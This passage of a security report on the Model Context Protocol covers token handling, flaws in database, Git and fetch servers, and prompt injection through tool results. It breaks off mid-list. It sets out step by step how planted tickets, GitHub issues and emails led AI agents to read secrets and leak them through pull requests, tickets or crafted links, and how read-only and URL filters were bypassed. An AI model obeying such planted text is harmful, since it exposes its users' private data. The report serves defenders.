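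The permitted design therefore uses two tokens. The host's token is valid only at the MCP server, and the server obtains another from the storage company's authorization server. The server may then hold tokens for all its users' storage accounts, and an intruder who reads them can access every account, much as the Mittwald attacker did with session tokens. The specification requires secure storage and recommends that access tokens expire quickly, which limits how long a stolen one is useful.

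### Theft of state handles

State handles are the identifiers that replaced protocol sessions in July 2026. Suppose the support firm adds tools for preparing a refund in several steps. The model calls `start_refund`, receives the handle `refund-1042`, and includes it in later calls that set the amount and confirm the payment.

An attacker who can call the same tools might guess a handle such as `refund-1043`, or find a real one in a log, and send it as an argument, just as the model would. If the server looks up the refund by the handle alone, the attacker can change another person's refund. Session numbers in the older protocol carried a similar risk, but they travelled in a header. A handle is in the model's context, so the model could also copy it into the arguments of another company's tool.

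Long random handles are hard to guess, and an expiry time limits how long a stolen one works. Neither stops an attacker from using a handle that leaks before it expires. For that case, *Security Best Practices* recommends storing the refund under both the handle and the user's identity. The server takes the identity from the verified token, so an attacker who presents someone else's handle won't find the refund.

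This protection depends on per-user tokens. If all employees' requests use the same key, the server cannot check whether the person using the handle is the one who started the refund.

### What the July 2026 revision tightened

Besides removing sessions, the revision addresses mix-up attacks, which are a particular concern because one host may connect to many servers, each with its own authorization server. The attack begins when the host starts a login with an authorization server that the attacker controls. The attacker redirects the employee's browser to a legitimate authorization server, where she logs in. That server returns a valid code, but the host's records still list the attacker's server as the one handling the login. The host therefore sends the code to the attacker, along with the one-time secret that should have protected it.

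Hosts must now record the name of the authorization server they chose and compare it with any name in the reply before they send the code anywhere. If the names differ, the host must stop. The protection is incomplete because the specification only recommends that authorization servers include their names. If a reply has no name and the authorization server hasn't announced that it supplies one, the host may proceed. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers expect a future version to require hosts to reject replies without a name.

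The Model Context Protocol list of changes also requires hosts to keep separate client credentials for each authorization server. If an MCP server moves to a different authorization server, the host must register again instead of reusing its old credentials. The revision also deprecates dynamic client registration, the automatic process used in the confused deputy attack. Under the preferred replacement, a host identifies itself with the web address of a document that describes it, so an authorization server can decide which domains to trust. Dynamic registration remains available for older systems, and the protocol's policy allows at least twelve months between deprecation and removal.

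The replacement is less reliable for hosts on a user's own computer. A malicious program there can identify itself with a well-known host's web address and have the login code sent to a local address where it is listening. The user then sees the well-known host's name on the login page. The specification recommends additional warnings, but the login server cannot tell from the document at that web address which local program will receive the code.

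Authorization as a whole remains optional. According to Zhou and colleagues, the first version of the protocol, in November 2024, required no authentication for remote servers, the March 2025 revision introduced OAuth, and the June 2025 revision required servers to check a token's audience. But the June text, Model Context Protocol (2025), still described authorization as optional for implementations, and the July 2026 text repeats this. A public server that accepts calls from anyone can therefore comply with the specification. The specification recommends, but does not require, narrow scopes, short-lived tokens and tying handles to users.

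An optional extension makes per-user access easier for companies. Under the standard procedure, each employee must authorize every server separately. In June 2026, the maintainers announced in *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (Carleton, 2026) that companies could manage this access centrally through their identity provider, the system that handles employees' logins. Anthropic, Microsoft and Okta are among the adopters. According to Model Context Protocol, an employee's servers are then connected at first login. This removes one excuse for using a shared key. It also removes the separate consent page for each server, so a permission that an administrator sets too broadly can apply to many employees who never reviewed it.

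### How servers handle credentials in practice

Some surveys of MCP servers examine the credential a server uses to reach the service behind it, while others test whether the server requires a credential from its callers.

*State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) reports the best-known survey of server credentials, conducted by Astrix, a company that sells credential management. Astrix collected 5,205 public code repositories and had a language model classify their README files, which explain how to install and use the software. About 53% called for static credentials, which are long-lived keys or tokens that someone creates by hand, and 8.5% used OAuth. The model could not identify the credential type in another 26.4%. Even if all of these used OAuth, static credentials would still be more common, at 53% against about 35%.

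The study measured documentation and did not test running servers. About 30% of the repositories did not contain a real server, and Skverer puts the collection at roughly 19% of an estimated 20,000 servers. The percentages therefore probably describe some 3,600 to 3,800 servers, not the 5,200 in the headline. The search also favoured popular repositories, so the results may not apply to the many little-used servers.

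Developers choose static keys partly for convenience and partly because some services behind the servers don't support OAuth. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) explains that users of those services have to supply long-term keys, which a server may then store in an insecure configuration file. Skverer found that 79% of the servers with API keys read them from environment variables. Astrix treats this as a weakness, although the MCP specification recommends it for local servers. The greater risk comes from what the key permits and how long it lasts.

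Early scans of public servers found many that did not require a login. Goldberg reports in *Exposing the Unseen* that the security firm Knostic found 1,862 MCP servers through Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. The researchers checked 119 by hand, and every one listed its tools without authentication. The claim that all the discovered servers were insecure rests on this sample. The search looked for servers that answered a stranger's opening message, so it probably missed those that required a login first. Knostic did not call any of the tools, and a server that lists its tools openly may still refuse to run them.

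Later counts used different methods, so they don't form a reliable trend. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Bitsight, a cyber risk company, had found roughly 1,000 public servers with no authorization in December 2025. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* counted 12,520 reachable MCP services on 28 April 2026 and more than 21,000 on 6 May. Censys began scanning for them only on 24 April, so much of the increase may be existing servers that the scanner had not found earlier.

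Censys obtained the name of at least one tool from 11,379 of the 12,520 services. Based on the tools' names, it classified 1,056 services as offering direct database access, often with arbitrary SQL. Censys did not run any of these tools and could not say how many led to real data. One server appeared to expose a company's production settings and API keys, but Censys concluded that it was probably a decoy or a test.

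Zhou and colleagues used two search engines to find candidate servers, contacted each one and confirmed 7,973 live remote servers. A manual check of 100 of these found one false positive. Among all the confirmed servers, 40.55% exposed their tools without authentication, 29.00% used static tokens or API keys, and 30.45% used OAuth. The researchers inspected a random selection of the open servers, and most appeared to be tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. One was a customer management system that its owner had meant for internal use, but anyone who could connect to it could query more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses.

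OAuth did not guarantee a secure login. Zhou and colleagues found at least one flaw in each of the 119 OAuth servers they could test, and 325 flaws in total. Flaws in dynamic client registration affected 96.6% of these servers. This rate doesn't generalize to all OAuth servers, because the researchers selected only those that supported dynamic registration, and about half of the OAuth servers in the full survey did not advertise it.

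In *Exposed by Design*, a smaller study from July 2026, Padilla (2026) actively tested 414 public servers and found that 91.8% lacked OAuth. The comparable figure from Zhou and colleagues is 69.55%, which combines servers with no authentication and servers with static credentials. Padilla's figure also includes servers that require a static token, so not all of those servers were open to anyone. The two studies also found their servers in different ways, and servers that restrict access are harder to test.

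Padilla also found that 41.6% of the servers he had confirmed in one round were gone about three days later. Many public servers may therefore be short-lived experiments, and counts of them are weak evidence about the servers companies run on internal networks, which none of these scans could reach.

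## What the server does with the call, and the flaws found there

Database roles and access tokens limit what a call can do. Within those limits, the outcome depends on the server's code, which turns the model's arguments into a database query, file path, web request or operating-system command. Researchers have found many flaws at this step, usually because the code doesn't properly check arguments that an attacker could have influenced.

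In *ToFu*, Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues (2026) demonstrated an especially direct way to control the arguments. A host recognizes a tool call by its format, so an attacker who knows the format can write a complete call and ask the model to repeat it word for word. The host then treats the model's copy as a real call and runs it. The attack worked on all six agent frameworks (software libraries for building hosts) that they tested.

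An attacker who can reach the server directly can call its tools without the model, so the server has to check every argument itself, even if the firm trusts its model. PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities* warns that a server may hide a tool from some users without stopping them from calling it.

### Raw SQL and fixed queries

Instead of `run_query`, the support assistant's firm could offer a tool called `get_payments`. Its developers would write the query in advance, with gaps for a customer number and a month. A manipulated model could then no longer delete a table or request all 40,000 customers' records in one call. It could still request one customer's records after another, so the server would also have to check that the employee is allowed to see each customer's records.

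Firms offer raw SQL mainly because the narrower tool can't answer questions its developers didn't anticipate, such as how many customers paid twice in September. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) notes that a traditional application would never run arbitrary SQL from a user, because that is essentially what an SQL injection attack achieves, but that AI agents often need open-ended tools.

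In an SQL injection, text that should be only a value becomes part of the command. It can happen in a fixed query if the server builds the query by pasting the value into it. Suppose a tool finds tickets by surname, and the server puts the name between quotation marks:

```
SELECT id FROM tickets WHERE surname = 'Silva'
SELECT id FROM tickets WHERE surname = 'O'Brien'
```

The query for Silva works. In the query for O'Brien, the apostrophe ends the value after the letter O, so the database tries to parse the rest of the name as SQL and returns an error. An attacker would instead write valid SQL after the apostrophe, and the database would run it with the server's permissions.

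The standard fix for SQL injection is a parameterized query, in which the server sends the command with a placeholder and sends the value separately. But placeholders work only for values, so if the model may also choose a table or database, the server has to check its name against a list of permitted names.

SQL injection, a flaw developers have known about for decades, has reappeared in new servers. Trend Micro found it in Anthropic's reference server for SQLite, a small database system. Reference servers are examples for other developers to learn from and copy. Anthropic had archived this one in May 2025 and planned no patch, so anyone using a copy has to fix it themselves.

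### Read-only modes that allow writes

A firm that needs raw SQL can at least try to prevent changes to the data by using the read-only mode that many servers offer. Some servers enforce this mode by inspecting the text of each query and rejecting it if it contains a forbidden word or doesn't begin with `SELECT`, the SQL command for reading. To be reliable, the inspection would have to recognize every way that database's version of SQL can change something, including commands the server's developers have never used.

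A read-only database role needs no such list, because the database interprets the whole command itself before it checks the role's permissions.

In the September talk *How to Hack "Read-Only" SQL MCP Servers Online (Fast)*, Hildebrand (2026) reported on 19 SQL servers described as read-only. He found vulnerabilities in 18 of them, each within 30 minutes. Nineteen servers are too few to estimate the rate among all SQL servers, but the speed suggests that the flaws weren't subtle. As an example of possible harm, he said an attacker could use a customer-service chatbot to change product prices or users' passwords.

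*MCP Servers for SQL* (Vivek, 2026) summarizes Hildebrand's earlier write-ups on 14 servers and sorts the failures into three patterns. Some servers had incomplete lists of forbidden words that left out `SET`, which can change a database user's password. Others allowed several statements in one query or missed a write inside a longer statement, and the rest pasted arguments into SQL. The official server for the MariaDB database was among the 14.

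ProxySQL, a program that sits between applications and their databases, had the several-statements problem in its `run_sql_readonly` tool. According to *CVE-2026-48774*, an entry in OSV, a public database of software flaws, the tool searched the query for forbidden text and checked that its first word was on an approved list. It then passed the whole query to the database over a connection that accepted several statements at once, so a query that began with a harmless `SELECT` could include a second statement that changed data.

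Sawicki, who found the flaw, used it to rename a table. The tool's response showed only the result of the harmless `SELECT`, so neither the model nor a person reading the output would have seen the change.

AWS, Amazon's cloud company, had a similar problem with its own Postgres server. AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) explains that the server's list of disallowed inputs was incomplete, so an attacker could change data by placing crafted SQL in content that a legitimate user submitted. Five days later, AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) disclosed a worse bypass in the same component. An attacker could use it to run operating-system commands on the host machine of a database that customers run themselves. Version 1.1.7 fixed the first flaw, and the second affected only earlier versions.

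AWS most strongly recommended connecting through a role with only the necessary privileges, so that "the database itself enforces the boundary regardless of what SQL reaches it". It also suggested making transactions read-only by default for that role. Withholding write permissions from the role matters more than setting this default, because a PostgreSQL session can switch the default off.

### Anthropic's archived Postgres server

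Anthropic's reference server for PostgreSQL ran the model's query inside a read-only transaction, in which PostgreSQL rejects all changes until the transaction ends. The server then cancelled the transaction. It didn't inspect the query text, but if the model sent a command to delete every table, PostgreSQL rejected it.

Datadog Security Labs found that the server accepted several statements in one query. An attacker could therefore end the read-only transaction with the first statement and delete data with the next. Only the permissions of the server's database account could then prevent the deletion. When the server afterward tried to cancel the transaction, PostgreSQL returned a warning that there was none.

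A restricted role would have stopped the deletion. But Datadog Security Labs showed that an attacker could still interfere with other users, because the server kept a few database connections open and reused them. The attacker could end the transaction and lower the query time limit to one millisecond on one of these connections. Any slower query that another user then sent over it would fail.

Datadog's patch makes the server send each query as a prepared statement, which PostgreSQL accepts only if it contains a single command. The patch also closes the connection after every call, so altered settings don't carry over.

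The first release, on 19 November 2024, contained the flaw, and another researcher reported it to Anthropic eight days later. Datadog reported it independently in April 2025. Anthropic fixed the code in its repository and archived the server on 29 May, but did not publish a corrected package. In August 2025, developers' software was still downloading the vulnerable package about 21,000 times a week.

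A query run under a read-only role can still return every record the role has permission to read, and in PostgreSQL a privileged role can also read files on the database's machine with a `SELECT`. After researchers bypassed the query parser in another server, Postgres MCP Pro, Forkast advised running the server under a role without these file privileges. Parsing a query properly is more reliable than searching it for words, but a program outside the database still decides whether to allow the query.

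### Akamai's findings in three database servers

Akamai reviewed official servers with an automated, AI-supported tool that examined how each one communicated with the system behind it. Akamai reported vulnerabilities in servers for Apache Doris and Apache Pinot, two database systems for analysing large amounts of data, and for Alibaba RDS, a managed database service.

| Server | What was missing | What an attacker gained | Response |
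|---|---|---|---|
| Apache Doris | A check on the argument that names the database | Arbitrary commands on the Doris database | Apache issued a patch in December 2025 |
| Apache Pinot | A login for requests over the network, and a query check beyond the first word | Queries on any table | StarTree, which wrote the server, added an optional login in October 2025 |
| Alibaba RDS | A login for one component | Table names and descriptions of their structure | Alibaba declined to fix it |

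The Doris server had the most security code of the three. It verified each user's token, assigned the user one of four clearance levels and checked queries before running them. Its query function took five arguments, including the query and the name of the database. The server checked the query but not the database name, which it placed in front of the query to form the final command. An attacker could therefore write SQL in the database name. The server also checked only the first part of the query. To exploit the flaw, the attacker needed access to a client connected to the server.

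The Pinot flaw required no such access. When the server's developers enabled network connections, it listened on every network interface of its machine and ran queries for anyone who could reach it. It checked only that a query began with `SELECT`. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10.0. Akamai says the flaw could allow a full takeover of the database, though its description shows only access through `SELECT` queries. The new login reduces the risk if a firm enables it, but the weak query check remained.

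At Alibaba, the exposed tool searched an index of table descriptions to help a model find the right table for a question. An outsider could learn how a firm organizes its data and where to look for sensitive records, but the tool didn't return the records. Alibaba judged the report "not applicable" for a fix, and Akamai then took it to CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws.

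Akamai presents the three servers as representative of a broader problem. But it names three affected servers out of about 300 and gives no overall count of weaker flaws, so readers can't estimate from its review how common the problem is. The review does show that elaborate security code can fail if a single argument bypasses it.

### Files and command-line options

Servers that work with files usually limit the model to one folder. To enforce the limit, the server must determine which file a path leads to after the operating system has interpreted it, because a path can contain symbols that mean "go up one folder" or pass through a link that points elsewhere. If the server checks only how the path begins, a call can reach files outside the permitted folder, a flaw called path traversal.

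A related problem is that Git and many similar command-line programs treat text that begins with a hyphen as an option, which changes what the program does. If a server passes an argument to Git without checking it, an attacker could supply an option in place of a file version and make Git write its output to a file of their choice.

Cyata found flaws of both kinds in Anthropic's Git server. Techzine describes three. The `git_init` tool could create a repository (a project folder with its history) anywhere on the computer. A second flaw let a call reach repositories outside the permitted ones. In the third, `git_diff`, which compares versions of files, passed unchecked text to Git.

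Together, the flaws let an attacker read, delete or overwrite files. They became more dangerous if the user had also connected Anthropic's file server, because the attacker could then run commands. A repository's settings can name commands for Git to run whenever it processes certain files. The attacker could have the model create a repository with the Git server, write a command into its settings with the file server, and then use Git in a way that ran the command. A review of either server alone could have missed this, because the file server only had to write a file, which was its normal function.

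The fixes came about six months after Cyata's report and removed `git_init`. Removing a tool that few users need is safer than adding another check, and it shortens the list of tools the model has to read.

### Requests to internal addresses

Some tools take a web address from the model and fetch the page. The server often runs inside a firm's network, where it can reach systems that outsiders can't. If it fetches any address it receives, an attacker who influences the model can use server-side request forgery (SSRF) to make the server contact those systems, and may get the response back.

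Cloud machines are a valuable target because many can get temporary credentials from an address that only the machine itself can reach. If a server fetches this address for an attacker, it may return the credentials in its result. The attacker can then use them from elsewhere, without going through the model or the server again.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reports that five organizations have fixed server-side request forgery (SSRF) flaws found by independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin. They are Google, JPMorgan, Weaviate (which makes a database for AI applications), France's digital directorate DINUM and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. Google's server for databases didn't check which network address it was contacting or restrict redirects from one web address to another, so an attacker could use a crafted path to send its requests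 to an internal system. Google rated the flaw high severity and added lists of allowed and blocked network addresses.

JPMorgan's server for searching documentation had two tools that fetched pages. One checked the address against an approved list, but the other fetched any address it received. JPMorgan had adapted the server from an AWS project that never fetched addresses supplied by the caller, so the flaw came from adding that ability.

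Mohiuddin had argued in May 2026 that the problem was structural and predicted that teams with no shared code would produce it independently. The five fixes support that prediction, but they are weaker evidence that MCP itself is the cause, because SSRF was already on a widely used list of the ten main web application risks in 2021. MCP does give developers many new chances to make the mistake. A public advisory documents Google's flaw, but Stanciuc relies on Mohiuddin for much of the detail about the others. None of the fixes shows that an attacker had used the flaws.

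A malicious server can turn the same attack against the host. During login, the server tells the host which web addresses to use, and one of them could lead to an internal system. Model Context Protocol recommends that hosts block private network addresses and check every redirect. It also advises developers not to write the address checks themselves, because an attacker can write the same network address in unusual forms. Even a correct check can fail if the attacker's domain points to a safe address during the check and an internal one afterwards. A proxy that controls all outgoing requests can block private addresses when the connection is made.

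### Commands that start local servers

To start a local server, the host passes a command and its arguments from a configuration entry to a function in the MCP programming kit. The function runs the command and communicates with the new program through its standard input and output (stdio). The command runs even if no server starts.

This may be harmless when users write the entry for their own computer. It becomes dangerous when someone else can supply it. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* describes several products in which this was possible:

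- Letta, an online platform for building agents, offered only remote servers in its menus, but its own machines also accepted local ones. OX changed the type in a network request and ran commands on Letta's production systems.
- LangFlow, an open-source tool for building AI applications, gave a session token to anyone who opened its page, and the token was enough to add a local server. OX found more than 915 LangFlow installations reachable from the internet.
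- Windsurf, a code editor, let its AI agent edit the configuration file. OX used instructions on a web page to make the agent add an entry, which Windsurf then ran without another action by the user.
- Flowise, another tool for building AI applications, allowed only certain commands and removed special characters. OX got past this with an option that makes one of the permitted commands run another.

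OX argues that Anthropic should change the programming kit because thousands of developers inherit its behaviour. It proposes, among other things, a fixed list of commands that developers approve in advance, and a setting with an alarming name that they must switch on before the kit runs arbitrary commands. Anthropic declined, saying that the user has to permit the change. ITPro reports that LangChain, whose widely used library passes commands to the same function, also called the behaviour expected. Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with stdio connections, and it holds developers responsible for securing their code.

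Anthropic's argument is reasonable for a user who installs a server on a laptop, because the function is meant to start local programs and the user can usually run the same command without it. The official guidance likewise describes stdio as "not inherently vulnerable", and requires any host with one-click installation to show the user the complete command and get approval before running it.

User permission doesn't address the flaws in Letta or LangFlow, where an outsider entered the command on someone else's machine. It also didn't protect Windsurf's users, because the editor didn't show them what would change. The developers of these products made their own serious mistakes, but a clearer warning in the programming kit might have prevented some of them.

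Flowise already had a list of allowed commands, and OX bypassed it through the arguments. The list OX proposes for the programming kit would therefore need to specify the allowed arguments too, which would make it harder to add servers that the developer hadn't anticipated. OX also suggests that the kit run only servers described in a manifest, a file that declares in advance what to start. This could be safer than a list of commands if an attacker can't write the manifest.

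The scale of the problem is uncertain. OX Security, which sells products that detect it, cites more than 150 million downloads, 7,000 public servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. Downloading the programming kit creates a vulnerability only if an outsider can influence the configuration, so the download count is a poor measure of how many systems an attacker could control. OX's firmer evidence is that it ran commands on six live platforms. When it published its findings, its table of ten product flaws listed three as patched.

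### Data crossing between customers

A remote server may handle many firms at once and must keep their data separate. In June 2025, Asana, which makes software for managing work, told customers that a bug in its MCP server could have exposed information from their accounts to users of the server at other organizations. The exposure required no attack or injected instructions. Asana found the bug on 4 June, about a month after launching the server, then took the server offline and restored it on 17 June. It said about 1,000 customers were affected.

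Servers can mix up customers in several ways. Suppose a server saves answers to common questions to avoid repeating work, and labels each answer only with the question. If an employee of one firm asks for open invoices and someone at a second firm later asks the same question, the server returns the first firm's invoices. As with state handles, the label must also include an identity taken from the verified token, here the firm's.

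Reused database connections can cause the same result if row-level security relies on a variable that identifies the current customer. Vivek, whose company sells database dashboards, warns that an ordinary `SET` command leaves the value in place after the request. If the server reuses the connection for another customer's request without setting the variable again, the database applies the previous customer's limits. `SET LOCAL` removes the value at the end of the transaction. This protects against a server that fails to reset the variable, but not against a model that can set it in its own SQL.

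A test with one customer won't reveal either bug. Developers need to send requests from at least two test customers, both in turn and at the same time, and check that none of them receives another's records.

### Flaws in 118 servers

The most detailed count of server flaws comes from *ToFu*, published in October 2026. Ananto and colleagues built a program that uses fuzzing, which means sending a tool many unusual or hostile arguments and observing what happens. Ordinary fuzzing looks for crashes, but a tool can open a forbidden file without crashing, so their program tests the tool against its description. For example, if an argument should name a file in the workspace, the program tries paths outside it and records which files the tool opens. A language model chooses the relevant checks and writes starting inputs, but it doesn't decide whether a result is a flaw.

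Researchers tested 273 open-source servers and found 508 possible flaws. They then reproduced the results by hand and read the code to see what each server was meant to do, so that a tool designed to run scripts wasn't counted as flawed just for running one. Removing 103 false alarms and 152 duplicates left 253 flaws in 118 servers, or 43% of those tested.

| Flaw | Number | What the tool does |
|---|---|---|
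| Reflected output | 115 | Returns an argument without making any web code in it harmless |
| Path traversal | 64 | Reaches files outside the permitted folder |
| Log injection | 58 | Lets an argument add false entries to a log |
| Server-side request forgery | 7 | Contacts an address it should not |
| Data exfiltration | 5 | Sends out sensitive information |
| Command injection | 3 | Runs an operating-system command hidden in an argument |
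| Leftover temporary file | 1 | Leaves a file behind after the call |

The flaws vary widely in severity. Reflected output and log injection make up 68% of them, but reflected web code does nothing unless something displays it as a web page, and a false log entry matters only when a person or program relies on the log. The 64 path traversals pose a more direct risk to private files.

The 43% figure applies to the servers that Ananto and colleagues could run. From a public collection, they kept Python or JavaScript projects with at least ten GitHub stars, a sign of popularity, and found 1,404 that offered tools. Most of these didn't install or run properly. Servers that needed a login or an outside database often dropped out, which may explain why the list of flaws contains no SQL injection. The study therefore provides little evidence about servers that connect models to companies' databases.

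Automated testing also misses flaws. Three identical runs each produced about 430 possible flaws, but only 342 appeared in all three. When Ananto and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 review the same 273 servers, it flagged 119, about the same number as the fuzzer, but only 71 servers were on both lists. They didn't verify all of Claude's reports, so some may be false alarms, but a clean result from one method is still weak evidence that a server is safe.

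### Repairs and containment

Developers can prevent many of these flaws by giving the model narrower tools. If the server uses a fixed query and passes the model's values separately, the model can't write its own SQL. A tool that lets the model choose a document from a list doesn't need to accept a file path. If a tool must accept free text, the server should check what that text will do once another program interprets it. For a file, this means finding its actual location. For a web address, the server must check the network address it connects to, including after a redirect.

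The system behind the server should enforce its own limits, since the server's checks may fail. For raw SQL, it should use a database account with few permissions and row-level security that the call's arguments can't change. Akamai recommends, at a minimum, a login for network connections, checks on all arguments and least privilege in the database.

A sandbox limits the damage that flawed or malicious server code can do by having the operating system restrict the files, network addresses and other programs the server can use. Model Context Protocol recommends that hosts start local servers with minimal access and let the user grant more, such as permission to read one folder. A container, which packages a program with its own view of the file system, is a common type of sandbox, but it provides little protection if the user gives it access to the entire disk.

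Ananto and colleagues saw the need for this in their own tests, with four servers that didn't come from an attacker. One deleted files outside its workspace, another followed a path out of the folder it was supposed to use, a third closed terminal sessions it hadn't opened, and a fourth started new processes without limit.

A sandbox can't block the access a server needs for its work. The support assistant's server must reach the customer database and use its credential. A sandbox could stop it from reading an employee's private files or contacting an unknown website, but `run_query` could still return 40,000 customer records if the database allowed it.

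A patch helps only if it reaches the software that people have installed, and the fix for Anthropic's Postgres package often did not. A firm needs a list of its servers and their versions, including copies that its developers have modified, because updating the original doesn't repair a copy. If the maintainer has abandoned a server or declined to fix a flaw, the firm must repair the server, replace it or disconnect it from private data.

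## Hidden instructions in the data a tool returns

An outsider may be able to steal data even through a server that checks every argument, runs a fixed query and returns exactly the rows the model requested. The outsider writes text somewhere that a tool will later read. When the tool returns this text, the model may follow it as an instruction, using the permissions it already has. The database then receives a valid command from an authorized account.

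Most of the flaws in the previous section came from code that a developer could repair, but prompt injection through tool results often involves no faulty code. An attacker can leave instructions in a ticket, a mailbox or a public web page, where they can stay for months until someone gives the model a task that brings them into its context. A server's operator can also plant instructions in tool descriptions, but in the cases below the operators were honest and the instructions came from strangers.

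### The lethal trifecta

The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, described the combination of abilities that makes this kind of theft possible:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker can control
- a way to communicate with the outside that could carry the data to the attacker

An attacker can steal data through hidden instructions only if the model can access private data, reads text from people the user doesn't trust, and can send data out. Without access to private data, an attacker who controls the model gains nothing worth stealing. If the model reads only text from people the user trusts, the attacker can't give it instructions. If it can't send anything out, the attacker never receives the records it collects.

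This holds even if the model obeys every instruction it reads. Willison considers that important because a model's responses vary between runs and attackers can phrase an instruction in endless ways. Vendors advertise filters that catch 95% of attacks, a rate he calls a failing grade in web security. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who sent 20 tickets would have a 64% chance of at least one success.

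To prevent this kind of data theft, the whole session must lack at least one of three things: private data, untrusted text, or a way to send data out. A user who connects a server that reads a company's files and another that browses the web has combined all three, because browsing both brings in untrusted text and can send data out. Willison criticizes MCP for encouraging such combinations. When researchers report an attack on a finished product, the vendor usually blocks the route by which data leaves, but no vendor can do this for a set of tools that users have combined themselves. A single tool can also supply more than one of the three. For example, a mailbox contains private messages, and anyone who knows the address can add text to it.

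### A support ticket on Supabase

Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, recounts a demonstration by General Analysis, a security firm, on the database service Supabase. The test database held customers' support messages as well as secret credentials. The people and programs that used it had different roles, which the access-control company Pomerium sets out in its analysis:

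| User | Database role | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | `anon`, for the public form | Their own tickets and messages |
| Support employee | A limited support role | Tickets and replies, but no sensitive tables |
| Developer's AI assistant | `service_role`, an administrator-level key | Every table, without row-level security |

The attack went as follows:

1. The attacker opens a ticket through the public form. The message instructs the coding assistant to read a table named `integration_tokens` and add its contents to the ticket.
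2. A developer asks the coding agent Cursor to list the latest tickets.
3. The model fetches the tickets through the Supabase server, and the attacker's message enters the context.
4. The model follows the message and reads `integration_tokens`, which its role permits.
5. It inserts the tokens into `support_messages`, as a new message on the attacker's ticket.
6. The attacker opens the ticket and reads the tokens. Row-level security allows this because the ticket is the attacker's own.

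The database enforced its permissions correctly at every step. Neither the attacker's role nor the support employee's could have read the tokens, so the fourth step would have failed if the assistant had used either role. Tokens of this kind usually give access to accounts on other services, so the damage might have spread beyond this database.

Supabase accepted in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) that connecting an agent to a live database without further safeguards risks a leak. It said that no leak of a customer's data through MCP had been reported, and it rejected the claim that MCP bypasses row-level security. This last disagreement is mostly about wording, because Supabase still enforced the row-level security policies, but `service_role` is exempt from them by design, so they didn't restrict the assistant.

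Supabase's developers had already tried to make the model ignore such messages. Their server wrapped query results in a warning not to follow commands inside them, and they tested the warning on weaker models, which are easier to fool. They also experimented with language models that look for dangerous content. According to Supabase, these measures reduced the risk but didn't eliminate it, and its main advice is now "Never connect AI agents directly to production data." That works for developers building and testing software, the people Supabase made the server for, but not for a firm whose support assistant needs the records of real customers.

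By July 2026 Supabase was hosting the server itself and recommending two settings. One limits the server to a single project, and the other runs queries as a read-only database user and disables the tools that change anything. The second setting blocks the route General Analysis used to get data out. Addresses copied from Supabase's dashboard include both settings, but the plain address in the server's installation instructions has neither, so a user who copies it gives the model read and write access to every project in the account.

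Supabase considers prompt injection the top concern even in read-only mode. The model can still bring personal data into the conversation, and another tool in the same session might then send it elsewhere.

### A public issue on GitHub

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a similar theft through the official server for GitHub, a site that hosts software projects. Anyone with an account can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. The owner may also have private repositories, and a model using the owner's access token may be able to read them all.

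Invariant Labs, a security firm, set up a GitHub user with a public repository for a simple Pac-Man game and several private repositories. It connected the GitHub server to the chat program Claude Desktop, running Claude Opus 4, and carried out this attack in May 2025:

1. The attacker files an issue on the game's repository that contains instructions for an AI agent.
2. The owner asks Claude to look at the open issues.
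3. Claude fetches the issues through the GitHub server and reads the planted instructions.
4. It uses the owner's token to read the private repositories.
5. It opens a pull request, a proposed change to the code, on the public repository and writes private information into it.
6. The attacker reads the pull request, as anyone can.

The pull request revealed the name of a private project, the user's salary and their plan to move to South America. By default, users must confirm each tool call in Claude Desktop, so an attentive one could have stopped the theft. But Invariant Labs notes that many users choose to always allow a tool and then stop watching what it does.

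Since the server's code had no flaw, Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub couldn't fix the problem by patching the server. It recommended that users limit the agent to the repositories it needs, and proposed a rule, enforced outside the model, that blocks calls to a second repository in the same session. Invariant Labs sells software for such rules, but the idea is sound because, with one repository per session, a public issue can't direct the model to private code in another. The rule also blocks legitimate tasks that involve two repositories.

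GitHub has since added several protections. In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that its hosted server would scan tool calls involving public repositories for exposed credentials and block any call that contained one, although most users can override the block. The scan wouldn't have stopped the leak in the demonstration, because a salary isn't a credential. GitHub warned that the scan doesn't prevent leaks of other data.

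In December, GitHub (2025) introduced a filter, on by default, that removes invisible characters and other hidden text from issues and pull requests. An attacker can still write instructions in visible text. The same release added lockdown mode, which users have to turn on. In public repositories, it stops the assistant from seeing issues, pull requests and comments written by people who don't have permission to change the code. This removes much of the untrusted text, but it also prevents the assistant from reviewing strangers' bug reports, which was the task in the demonstration.

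Lockdown mode later turned out to have a flaw. GitLab's *CVE-2026-48529* (2026), a vulnerability database entry, explains that a server shared by several users ran its lockdown checks with the first user's credentials, no matter who made the request. According to Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-48529*, the check could therefore return the wrong result for a later user and let an outsider's text reach the model.

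### How the data gets out

In both demonstrations, the data left through a tool for writing messages or code. Any request to a web address can also carry data, because the sender can add text to the end of the address and the site's owner can read that text in a log.

Images can leak private data even without a tool call. When a chat program displays an answer with an image, it requests the image from the address the model wrote. A manipulated model can write an address on the attacker's site with private data at the end. The user doesn't have to click anything, and the image may be too small to notice. An ordinary link can also carry data if the user clicks it. Search queries can leak data too, as the earlier tests of research agents showed.

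Vendors have restricted these requests, but researchers have repeatedly found ways around the restrictions. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* describes two attacks by the security firm Radware. In the first, ShadowLeak, hidden text in an email made ChatGPT's deep research mode add data from the victim's Gmail inbox to a web address and open that address. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so security software on the victim's network couldn't detect it. OpenAI then limited ChatGPT to opening addresses exactly as it had received them.

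Radware bypassed this limit with ZombieAgent, published in January 2026:

1. The attacker sends an email with instructions and a large set of ready-made links. Each link stands for one character at one position in the stolen text.
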